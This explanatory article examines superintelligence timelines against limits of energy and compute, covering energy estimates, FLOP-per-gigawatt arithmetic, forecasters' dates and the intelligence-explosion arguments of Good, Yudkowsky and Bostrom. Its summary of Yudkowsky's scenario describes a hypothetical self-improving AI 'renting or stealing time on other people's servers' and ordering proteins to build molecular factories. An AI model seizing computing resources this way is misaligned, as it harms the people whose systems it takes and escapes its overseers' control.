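# Superintelligence timelines and the limits of energy and compute

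## Superintelligence, timelines, compute and energy explained

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built one. Some researchers and forecasters expect it within years or a few decades, often because they think AI will take over AI research and speed it up. Critics reply that this view leaves out electricity and chips. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) estimates that a superintelligence running on present-day semiconductors would draw between a thousand and a trillion times the generating capacity of the United States. Much of the disagreement depends on what each side means by "superintelligence", "compute" and "limit".

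### Who holds the short timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a defined level of capability. It is most useful as a probability distribution, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. When a forecaster gives a single year, it is usually the median. The full distribution matters for energy because a power shortage could delay the later dates without changing the early ones.

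Many of the shortest timelines come from what are loosely called the AI-risk communities, which are overlapping networks around the web forum LessWrong, the effective altruism movement, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the forecasters at the AI Futures Project and the research group Forethought. They share a vocabulary and a concern about AI risk but disagree about dates, mechanisms and odds.

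Many people who expect superintelligence soon are afraid of it, and would welcome a ten-year delay caused by a shortage of power stations. Critics sometimes call short timelines "optimistic", but the word fits only the predicted speed of progress.

### How far above human

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, a lower bar than superintelligence. Discussions of superintelligence usually start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes it in a long list of competing definitions. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify which humans the intellect must exceed, or how many of them at once.

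*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, sets a very high bar for ASI, which has to beat large, well-organised groups of experts on virtually every task. As an illustration, the report suggests a problem that would take tens of thousands of experts ten years with the technology of 2010, and that an ASI would finish in a tenth of the time or less. Even so, it says, an ASI would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". The report sets a low bar for AGI, at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Its gap between AGI and ASI is therefore much larger than that of a forecaster whose AGI already matches top professionals, and two people who name the same year may be predicting quite different machines.

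The choice of bar has a direct effect on the energy bill. Stiefel and Coggan's estimate is a product of four numbers:

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

E(brain) is the 12 watts a human brain uses, f is how much less efficient computers are than brains, and G is the number of humans the machine must outdo combined. The margin, s, is set at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts if G is eight billion and 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts if G is one. The difference of almost ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) comes entirely from the choice of G.

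Even the lower figure is about 800 times US capacity, and it depends heavily on f. Stiefel and Coggan put f at 2.7 × 10¹³, an estimate they scaled up to a human brain from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. The project's supercomputer drew 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity in ten million neurons. Their argument rests on the premise that an equally intelligent machine must do an equal amount of computation, whatever its design. They allow that a less literal copy of the brain might save a factor of a thousand at most.

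That premise looks less plausible now. Genewein and colleagues report that recent AI systems have ported a 500,000-line program to another language in under two weeks and produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. None of these systems simulates synapses. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that all the AI chips the major makers had sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts in total, roughly 1/30,000 of Stiefel and Coggan's lower figure. This shows that a machine can do a lot of difficult cognitive work without the energy needed to simulate a brain. It doesn't show that superintelligence would need little energy, since none of these systems is superintelligent.

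### What the computing is for

Compute is computing power. Its basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. People measure a training run by its total FLOP and a chip by its FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse.

AI companies use compute in three main ways. Training fits a model's parameters to data. Inference runs the finished model, so the compute it needs grows with use. Experiments test ideas before a company commits to a big training run, and they use more compute than most outsiders suppose. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI also used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Counting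 only the final training run therefore leaves out most of the cost of developing a future AI.

The division also matters for the idea that AI will improve itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats training, experimental and inference compute as separate inputs to AI research, because a shortage of any one could hold the research back even if the others were plentiful.

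Physical compute is only part of the story, since software improves too. Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. One yardstick in Cunningham and colleagues is the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019: it fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Multiply physical compute by algorithmic efficiency and the result is effective compute, the quantity that most forecasts extrapolate. Genewein and colleagues build their growth rate from three trends:

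- compute per dollar improves about 1.5 times a year;
- spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times a year;
- algorithmic efficiency grows about 3 times a year, and perhaps as much as 6.

The product is 11.25, rounded down to 10, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year. The threefold software gain needs no additional power stations.

This result may overstate the margin against an energy shortage, because multiplying the three factors treats them as independent, and they may not be. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued growth in compute. If the supply of chips stalled, the software factor might well shrink too.

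### From gigawatts to FLOP

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and drawing that much for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of energy, while drawing it for 100 days uses 2.4. The electricity bill depends on energy, but whether a company can switch its chips on at all depends on power, because the turbines, grid connection and cooling have to cope with the peak. One gigawatt is roughly the capacity of one of the biggest AI sites in existence. The largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with a capacity in November 2026 of about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

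How much training does a gigawatt buy? The customary unit is Nvidia's H100 chip, and the sum has three steps:

- At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, counting its share of the surrounding equipment, 1 GW runs about 700,000 chips.
- At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, they have a peak speed of 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.
- Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they deliver about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

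The figure of 1.4 kilowatts per H100 is a little low if it has to cover cooling. An H100 alone is rated at 700 watts, according to MUFG's *Chart of the Day* (2026). Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, which gives 1.27 kilowatts before cooling. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, equates 10 GW of computing equipment with 7.3 million H100s, or 1.4 kilowatts each, also before cooling. With cooling included, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* allows up to about 1.5 kilowatts. Epoch AI also derived a ratio of 2.44 between a whole site's power and its chips' power from newer Nvidia systems, which would make it 1.7. So the conversion holds for a gigawatt of "IT power", meaning the computing equipment alone, but a gigawatt for the whole site can run up to a sixth fewer H100s.

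An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the 8-bit speed to define the H100-equivalent, on the grounds that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. This unit expresses a quantity of AI chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power.

Newer chips draw more power but do more computation per watt. MUFG puts Nvidia's B200 at 1,200 watts and the Rubin generation at 2,300. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates that 10 GW would power about 3.7 million of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems, enough to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, even at 30% utilisation. Colossus 2, a 2026 data centre belonging to Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, has about 946 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI projected that it would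 have 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July, or nearly 1.2 million per gigawatt.

| Hardware | Chips per GW | Number format, utilisation | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, IT power only | 700,000 | 16-bit, 40% | 2.4 × 10²⁷ |
| H100, cooling at the high estimate | 590,000 | 16-bit, 40% | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |
| GB200 systems, from Epoch AI | 370,000 | 8-bit, 30% | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| Colossus 2, from Epoch AI | 1.2 million H100-equivalents | 8-bit, 40% | 8 × 10²⁷ |

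A gigawatt powers over three times as much training in the bottom row as in the top row. Switching to 8-bit numbers, which the H100 also supports, accounts for a factor of two, and better chips account for the remaining factor of about 1.7. Forecasts in gigawatts and forecasts in FLOP can therefore differ severalfold even when the forecasters agree on the underlying facts.

### Four things "unbounded" can mean

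The charge that short timelines assume unbounded energy and compute runs together four claims. They need different answers.

Almost nobody believes that resources, or progress itself, could literally be infinite, so proving that the universe is finite would refute very few people. Infinity does appear in the mathematics of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design better AI, which then helps even more. If the growth rate keeps rising with the level already reached, the curve goes to infinity at a finite date, but people can use such an equation without believing that real progress would be infinite. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of curve. Most people use it for any rapid, accelerating growth in AI capability driven by AI's own research, an idea that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Forethought's *How Far Can AI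 Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which takes intelligence explosions seriously, calls infinite progress implausible and expects every source of improvement to level off.

A separate assumption, that resources will grow as fast as the forecast requires, can fail within a few years. Suppose hardware spending keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat, so the power they need would grow at about the same pace. Starting from 30 GW in 2025, four years of that growth gives nearly 1,200 GW, about the entire generating capacity of the United States in 2022. The growth must slow at some point, and a given timeline depends on whether that happens before or after the date when the forecaster expects AI to no longer need further growth in hardware.

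A third claim is that limits exist but are too far away to matter. Forethought estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, and that chips could improve by about 6 before they approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. These figures are rough, as Forethought acknowledges, and even if they are right, they don't show how quickly progress will happen, so they are compatible with superintelligence in 2030 or in 2130. Forethought adds that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physics does.

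Finally, a forecaster may hold that AI progress can accelerate without any additional resources. In a software-only intelligence explosion, better algorithms drive the acceleration while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for the general condition, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. On this view, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency makes a gigawatt's 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP worth 2.4 × 10²⁸. Delays to power stations don't count against this claim. A critic would have to show either that new algorithms depend on ever larger experiments, and so on more chips, or that good ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

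## When AI-risk forecasters expect superintelligence

The shortest forecasts leave little time for a shortage of power stations to affect AI development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Such a system would make human AI researchers obsolete, but by the group's own definitions it would not yet be a superintelligence. Other people close to the AI-risk communities think superintelligence is probably decades away, or decline to name a date.

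### From an automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a simulation from which the group draws many of its dates. It has five milestones:

- An Automated Coder (AC) can do all of an AI company's coding, replacing the whole coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of the company's AI research. It matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.
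- A Superintelligent AI Researcher is better than the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. This is what the group means when it uses the word AGI.
- An ASI is better than the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

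That last bar is well below the one Genewein and colleagues set, since their ASI has to beat large organisations of experts.

The simulation extrapolates measured coding ability until it reaches the Automated Coder. Once AI does all the coding, a company can set up its experiments faster, though this helps less if the experiments have to wait for chips. The AI's research taste keeps improving until it matches the best human's. From then on the AI does the research that improves its own taste, but each gain takes more research effort than the last. The speed of the takeoff depends on which effect is stronger. Some runs get from SAR to ASI in months, while in others the acceleration fades and the company needs more compute before it can go further.

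This model contains limits on compute. Its authors also see a significant chance that growth in compute and other inputs will slow soon, with chip production, investment and energy among the possible causes.

The step from AI research to other fields is the least certain part of the forecast, and the group calls its conversion between the two very rough. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow an Automated Coder within a year, and 60% within three years. Knowing exactly when AI would take over coding would therefore still leave the date of superintelligence uncertain by years.

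### The dates people give

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought forward the Automated Coder medians of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland by about a year and a half each. Their TED-AI medians moved earlier by a similar amount, to around mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland.

The AI Futures Project's August update changed the dates only slightly, but it clarified an assumption that earlier forecasts had left vague. The dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The forecast still accounts for shortages, because the growth of compute is an input. The group has separately proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, but that date is a policy goal rather than a forecast.

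Paul Christiano, who once led safety research at OpenAI and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, has given one of the few recent probability estimates for superintelligence itself. He puts the chance at about one in three within a year if development continues at its current pace, according to *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」* (2026), a Japanese article carried by HeadTopics. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the odds of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than even. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

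Some people who take the prospect just as seriously expect superintelligence later. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who fears that it could bring catastrophe, offered a "weakly-held guess" of one to three decades in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). Erdil and Barnett, then both researchers at Epoch AI, compared their timelines in a 2025 podcast and thought they had roughly the longest and shortest on the staff. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would be fatal whenever it came, but they decline to predict when it will come.

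For comparison with the wider field, the AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics' forecasts and the average forecast across questions on Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where the public predicts events.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median or probability | Conditions and caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1/3 within a year | Current pace continues |
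| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Longer if labs or governments slow things down |
| Kokotajlo | Aug 2026 | SAR | 50% before 2029 | As fast as technically feasible |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | Aug 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by Jan 2030, 80% by Jan 2035 | As fast as technically feasible |
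| Kokotajlo | Apr 2026 | Automated Coder; TED-AI | Mid-2028; about mid-2029 | Unclear whether slowdowns count |
| Lifland | Apr 2026 | Automated Coder; TED-AI | Mid-2030; about mid-2033 | Unclear whether slowdowns count |
| Metaculus and Manifold | Dec 2025 | AGI | 50% by 2030 | Average over several questions |
| Barnett | About 2025 | Economic growth above 5% for a couple of years | 10 to 15 years | Depends on the economy as well as on AI |
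| Erdil | About 2025 | AI that can do any remote job | About 30 years | Down from 40 in 2023 |
| Nielsen | Dec 2024 | ASI | One to three decades | No strong action or disaster |
| AI academics | 2023 | Machines beat humans at every task; all occupations automatable | 2047; 2116 | Answers varied with the wording |

Different definitions explain much of the spread. Lifland's two April medians, given on the same day, are three years apart. In the 2023 survey, the dates for two descriptions of AGI were 69 years apart, and it's hard to see why machines that outperform people at every task would need another 69 years to be able to do every job. The academics also gave very different answers depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year matching a given probability. The AI Futures Project concludes that most of them hadn't thought much about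 the question. That seems right, and neither of the survey's two dates deserves much weight.

Even people who regularly use the word "superintelligence" mean different things by it. Mowshowitz applies it to a system that can fully automate AI research, which is three milestones before ASI on the AI Futures Project's list. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". A reader who sees only that headline can't tell which milestone the experts mean.

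Erdil expects an AI that can do any remote job around 2055, some 25 years after Kokotajlo expects a TED-AI. The two definitions are quite close, so they don't explain the gap. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* traces much of Erdil's disagreement with Lifland to differences in how they interpret benchmarks. Someone can expect AI to score very well on tests and still doubt that the scores are strong evidence that it can do a job.

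Erdil doubts it on evolutionary grounds. Computers needed about five orders of magnitude of hardware and software progress to go from a decent club player to a world champion at chess. He argues that people differ that much at chess because evolution never optimised them for it. But nearly everyone is good at carrying out a plan, noticing that it has failed and trying something else, which suggests that evolution selected strongly for those skills and that they will be difficult to build into machines. His example at the time was an AI system that had needed 72 hours to get through an early cave in a Pokémon game.

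Coding agents have weakened that example. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's Claude Code reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release, so customers presumably find that it can do useful work without getting stuck. But software is one occupation, and Erdil's forecast covers every job that someone could do remotely.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, supplies the data for the best-known forecasting method. Its researchers collect coding tasks and time skilled people doing them. They then run AI systems on the same tasks and, for each system, fit a curve of success rate against the time a person needs. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Forecasters who care about reliability use the 80% horizon, which is shorter.

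Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the simplest forecast depends only on today's horizon H₀, the doubling time D, and the horizon H* at which AI could take over the work in question.

time remaining = D × log₂(H* / H₀)

Suppose, for illustration, that the 80% horizon is now eight hours and a year of work is 2,000 hours. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of three years, and horizons double every 5.5 months, the wait is about 53 months. If it needs only one year and the doubling time is four months, the wait is 32 months. Kokotajlo made both changes in April 2026. He based the faster doubling on data from new models and a revised set of METR tasks. The lower required horizon was his judgement about what the measurements mean, made because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

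The AI Futures Project also expects the doublings to speed up. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so the curve must at some point rise to infinity, though this doesn't require infinite computing power. The forecast date depends heavily on the curve's shape. In December 2025 Kokotajlo found that assuming a purely exponential trend, with his other settings unchanged, delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

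METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes the same criticism more forcefully. Changing the AI Futures Model's parameter for how much easier or harder each successive doubling gets can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note's author suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the matter. Kokotajlo also doubts the measure, because METR timed more skilled people on the longer tasks and because a system can improve on some tasks yet end up with a shorter measured horizon.

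By August 2026 the group preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guessed that the uplift was then 2, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would provide an uplift of 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

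The threshold for uplift is clearer than the one for the time horizon, but current uplift is not well known. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, which Kokotajlo thinks is probably an overestimate. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and using it in the same calculation moves the date to spring 2030.

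A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo found somewhat encouraging. But the agreement may be weak evidence, since the same few people guessed the inputs for all three.

 The group concedes that it may have leaned subconsciously towards inputs that confirmed its existing views.

### Estimating the compute required

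The older method is to estimate how much computing a brain does and when machines will be able to match it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, used it in 1988 to predict human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and later moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg used it to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s.

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) turned the idea into a detailed model. Its target was transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The argument has four steps:

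- Estimate how much computation a brain performs. Cotra's central figure was around 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about what one H100 does.
- Estimate how much compute it would take to train a system of roughly that size. She weighed several answers, or "anchors", which ran from the experience of one human childhood to the whole of animal evolution.
- Reduce the requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
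- Find the year in which somebody could afford what remains.

The last step requires assumptions about money and hardware. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, after which it could grow only as fast as that economy. The best-known compute forecast from these communities therefore assumed limited resources from the start. Her median forecast was 2050, and in 2022 she brought it forward to 2040.

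Stiefel and Coggan also start from the brain, but they estimate the power needed to simulate its biology. Their figures imply that matching a single brain would take about 3 × 10¹⁴ watts, eleven orders of magnitude more than an H100 draws. Training a machine of the kind Cotra had in mind takes far more compute than running it, but it only has to be trained once for all its copies.

Later models added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gave 2040 with his original settings. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and with updated data the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

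The AI Futures Project thinks this approach has a surprisingly good record. That verdict is generous given Moravec's first date, and nobody can check the other dates until human-level AI arrives. The record does show that two of the main inputs, compute and algorithms, have recently exceeded expectations.

### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) collects an unusually complete record of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year. It reached 2027 in December 2022, stayed there for two years, and then moved later, to the end of 2030, by January 2026. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then later to 2035 that November. Both forecasts moved earlier again in April 2026.

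Some of the slippage in 2025 came from mistakes in the group's model. The version published alongside *AI 2027* made no allowance for software progress getting harder. It also left out the compute that experiments need, so critics who said the early forecasts neglected compute were right about that version. Correcting these and other problems pushed back the model's date for a superhuman coder, a slightly higher bar than the Automated Coder, by three to five years.

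Other forecasters revised their timelines in much the same pattern. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) tracks people who have published at least two dated forecasts. In 2023 and 2024, most moved their forecasts earlier. Most of those who revised during 2025 moved them later, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The comparison is loose because it matches up different definitions of AGI and relies on guesses for some of the uncertainty ranges.

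Of the forecasts that can already be checked, some expected slower progress than occurred and others expected faster. Lifland says he badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. Erdil expected AI to take about twice as long as it did to approach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he was too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. The scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at 75%. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues had called 2027 the most likely single year, with medians somewhat later. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, to which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave only about a 6% chance.

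Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts have not moved closer together with more evidence. When a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed this out, Lifland agreed that it was somewhat concerning. The two forecasters use the same model and data, so the remaining gap comes from the inputs each has to guess.

The forecasts jumped in November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought many people should have made it months earlier,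 based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace.

Much now depends on that one estimate. Christiano also relies on it, along with the recent flood of mathematical results from AI. METR could not publish some of the underlying data, and it would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3 times, with the same 80% share, AI would be speeding up progress by only about a quarter.

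## The original argument for an intelligence explosion

Forecasts in which superintelligence soon follows automated AI research rest on an argument from the 1960s. I. J. Good had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

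1. People will build a machine that is better than any human at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual task.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people can.
4. People, or the machine itself, can build the new design fairly quickly and at a bearable cost.
5. The new machine can do the same again, and the gains don't shrink too fast from one round to the next.
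6. Machine intelligence therefore leaves human intelligence far behind in a short time.

Chips and energy matter most at step 4, while most of the later debate has been about step 5.

Good considered what the hardware would cost. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, he put the cost of simulating a human brain at around $100 billion, and he doubted that anyone would pay more than about £100 million. He also guessed that once engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost might make it ultraintelligent. His only remark on energy was that the low power consumption of supercooled components would be valuable. In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) imagined people asking the machine to design "a far more economical and larger machine", so he expected the hardware to grow along with the intelligence. He didn't estimate how long the new equipment would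 take to build.

### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, concentrated on step 5. He compared self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows exponentially. For AI, k stands for the return on investing intelligence in making more intelligence. He described three possibilities:

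- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. An AI that puts in an amount of work w gains only log(w). If w is 1,000, the gain is 3 (in base 10), and reinvesting it raises the next gain only to 3.0013.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and no single system gets far ahead of the rest.
- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1, and the AI can reinvest its gains on short timescales.

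Yudkowsky favoured the intelligence explosion hypothesis. Part of his evidence was that evolution hadn't needed ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Humans had also made all their discoveries without being able to enlarge or redesign their own brains, which an AI could do. He admitted that other evidence, from scientific output to computer chess, showed quite different curves.

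The reactor also shows why it matters how long each round takes. Its k was 1.0006, and it took two minutes to double its output because 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late. With the same k and no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, new code can be ready in hours, whereas a new chip factory takes years. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI therefore starts with the fast options, rewriting its own software and renting or stealing time on other people's servers. He pointed out that a gain of 0.1% an hour beats a hundredfold gain in a year. The hourly gain compounds to roughly 6,300-fold over a year.

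He accepted that improvements to code would eventually reach a limit. By then, he thought, the AI might be able to predict how proteins fold, order custom proteins from laboratories, and use them to make molecular factories that build much faster processors. This is the weakest part of the scenario. AI systems have since become very good at predicting protein structures, but nobody has built such a factory.

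Yudkowsky did discuss energy, in terms of what physics permits. A brain uses about 20 watts. At room temperature, Landauer's limit would allow that much power to erase 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, so he estimated that a mind could in principle think a million times faster than a brain without using more power. Such a mind would be more than nineteen orders of magnitude more efficient than the computers in Stiefel and Coggan's estimate, because he was describing a physical limit and they started from a real supercomputer. Yudkowsky's calculation shows that physics allows much more efficient computers, but engineers still have to work out how to build them.

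### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. By these definitions the formula is always true, much as distance is always average speed multiplied by time, so making a prediction requires further assumptions about how the two quantities change. The formula has no separate term for chips or electricity, so a shortage of either has to be counted as less design effort or higher recalcitrance.

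To see how much recalcitrance matters, suppose that the machine does all the design work and that its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. In every case, I starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate, g, of about 3.9% a month, which would double it in 18 months if compounded.

| Recalcitrance | Growth equation | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = gI² | 13 months | 26 months |
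| Constant | dI/dt = gI | 18 months | 15 years |
| Rises as √I | dI/dt = g√I | 22 months | About 130 years |
| Rises as I | dI/dt = g | 26 months | About 2,200 years |

After a year, the machine is between 1.5 and 1.9 times as intelligent as at the start in all four cases. It would therefore be hard to tell from early progress which curve the machine was on. With constant recalcitrance, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort from a smarter machine exactly cancels the extra difficulty, and growth is linear.

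Bostrom's explosion comes from the top row. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosopher's critique of the whole argument, Thorstad (2024) reports that intelligence in Bostrom's model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Those figures fit a version of the top row in which human researchers also contribute a constant effort, equal to the machine's own at the start.

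By Thorstad's count, Bostrom gave five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers might quickly improve the first computer emulation of a human brain. They might feed an AI far more knowledge, or run it on more hardware. A single clever insight might be enough to produce a rapid gain, or an AI's general reasoning might become good enough to improve itself. Thorstad finds the first three plausible but thinks the gains from them would soon run out, and he thinks the last two merely restate the hope of an explosion. He is right that one rapid improvement doesn't show that rapid improvement would continue through a thousandfold gain.

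### Hardware overhang

Bostrom thought an explosion could begin without new chips because of what he called hardware overhang. If software is the last part of human-level AI to be developed, the world may already have much more computing power than one copy needs. The developer could then run a huge number of copies, or fewer copies at high speed, without waiting for a new factory or power station.

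The size of the overhang depends on how much computing power one copy needs. If a human-level program ran on one H100, as Cotra's central estimate for the brain suggests, a gigawatt could run about 700,000 copies. Stiefel and Coggan's estimate implies that a single copy would need around 300,000 gigawatts, in which case there would be no overhang.

The idea looks most convincing if researchers discover the right software while most of the world's chips are being used for something else. Recent AI development has been less like that, since companies have made their systems more capable partly by using as many chips as they could get. An overhang can still occur, because a company that has finished training a system can use the same chips to run copies of it. But those copies would have to share the chips with paying customers and AI research experiments. An overhang also increases design effort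 only once, after which growth has to come from better software or more chips.

Thorstad objects that decades of rapid hardware growth haven't produced astronomical gains in intelligence. This is a fair objection to the idea that faster chips are enough, but it only slightly weakens the overhang argument, because for most of those decades no software could do AI research, however many chips it had.

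### An extraordinary claim

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI might reach roughly human intelligence, but he disputes the singularity hypothesis. He defines it as the prediction that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than that of the average human, and he thinks a claim that strong needs correspondingly strong evidence. Thorstad (2022), the working paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, called the growth assumptions "implausible", which the published version softened to "undersupported".

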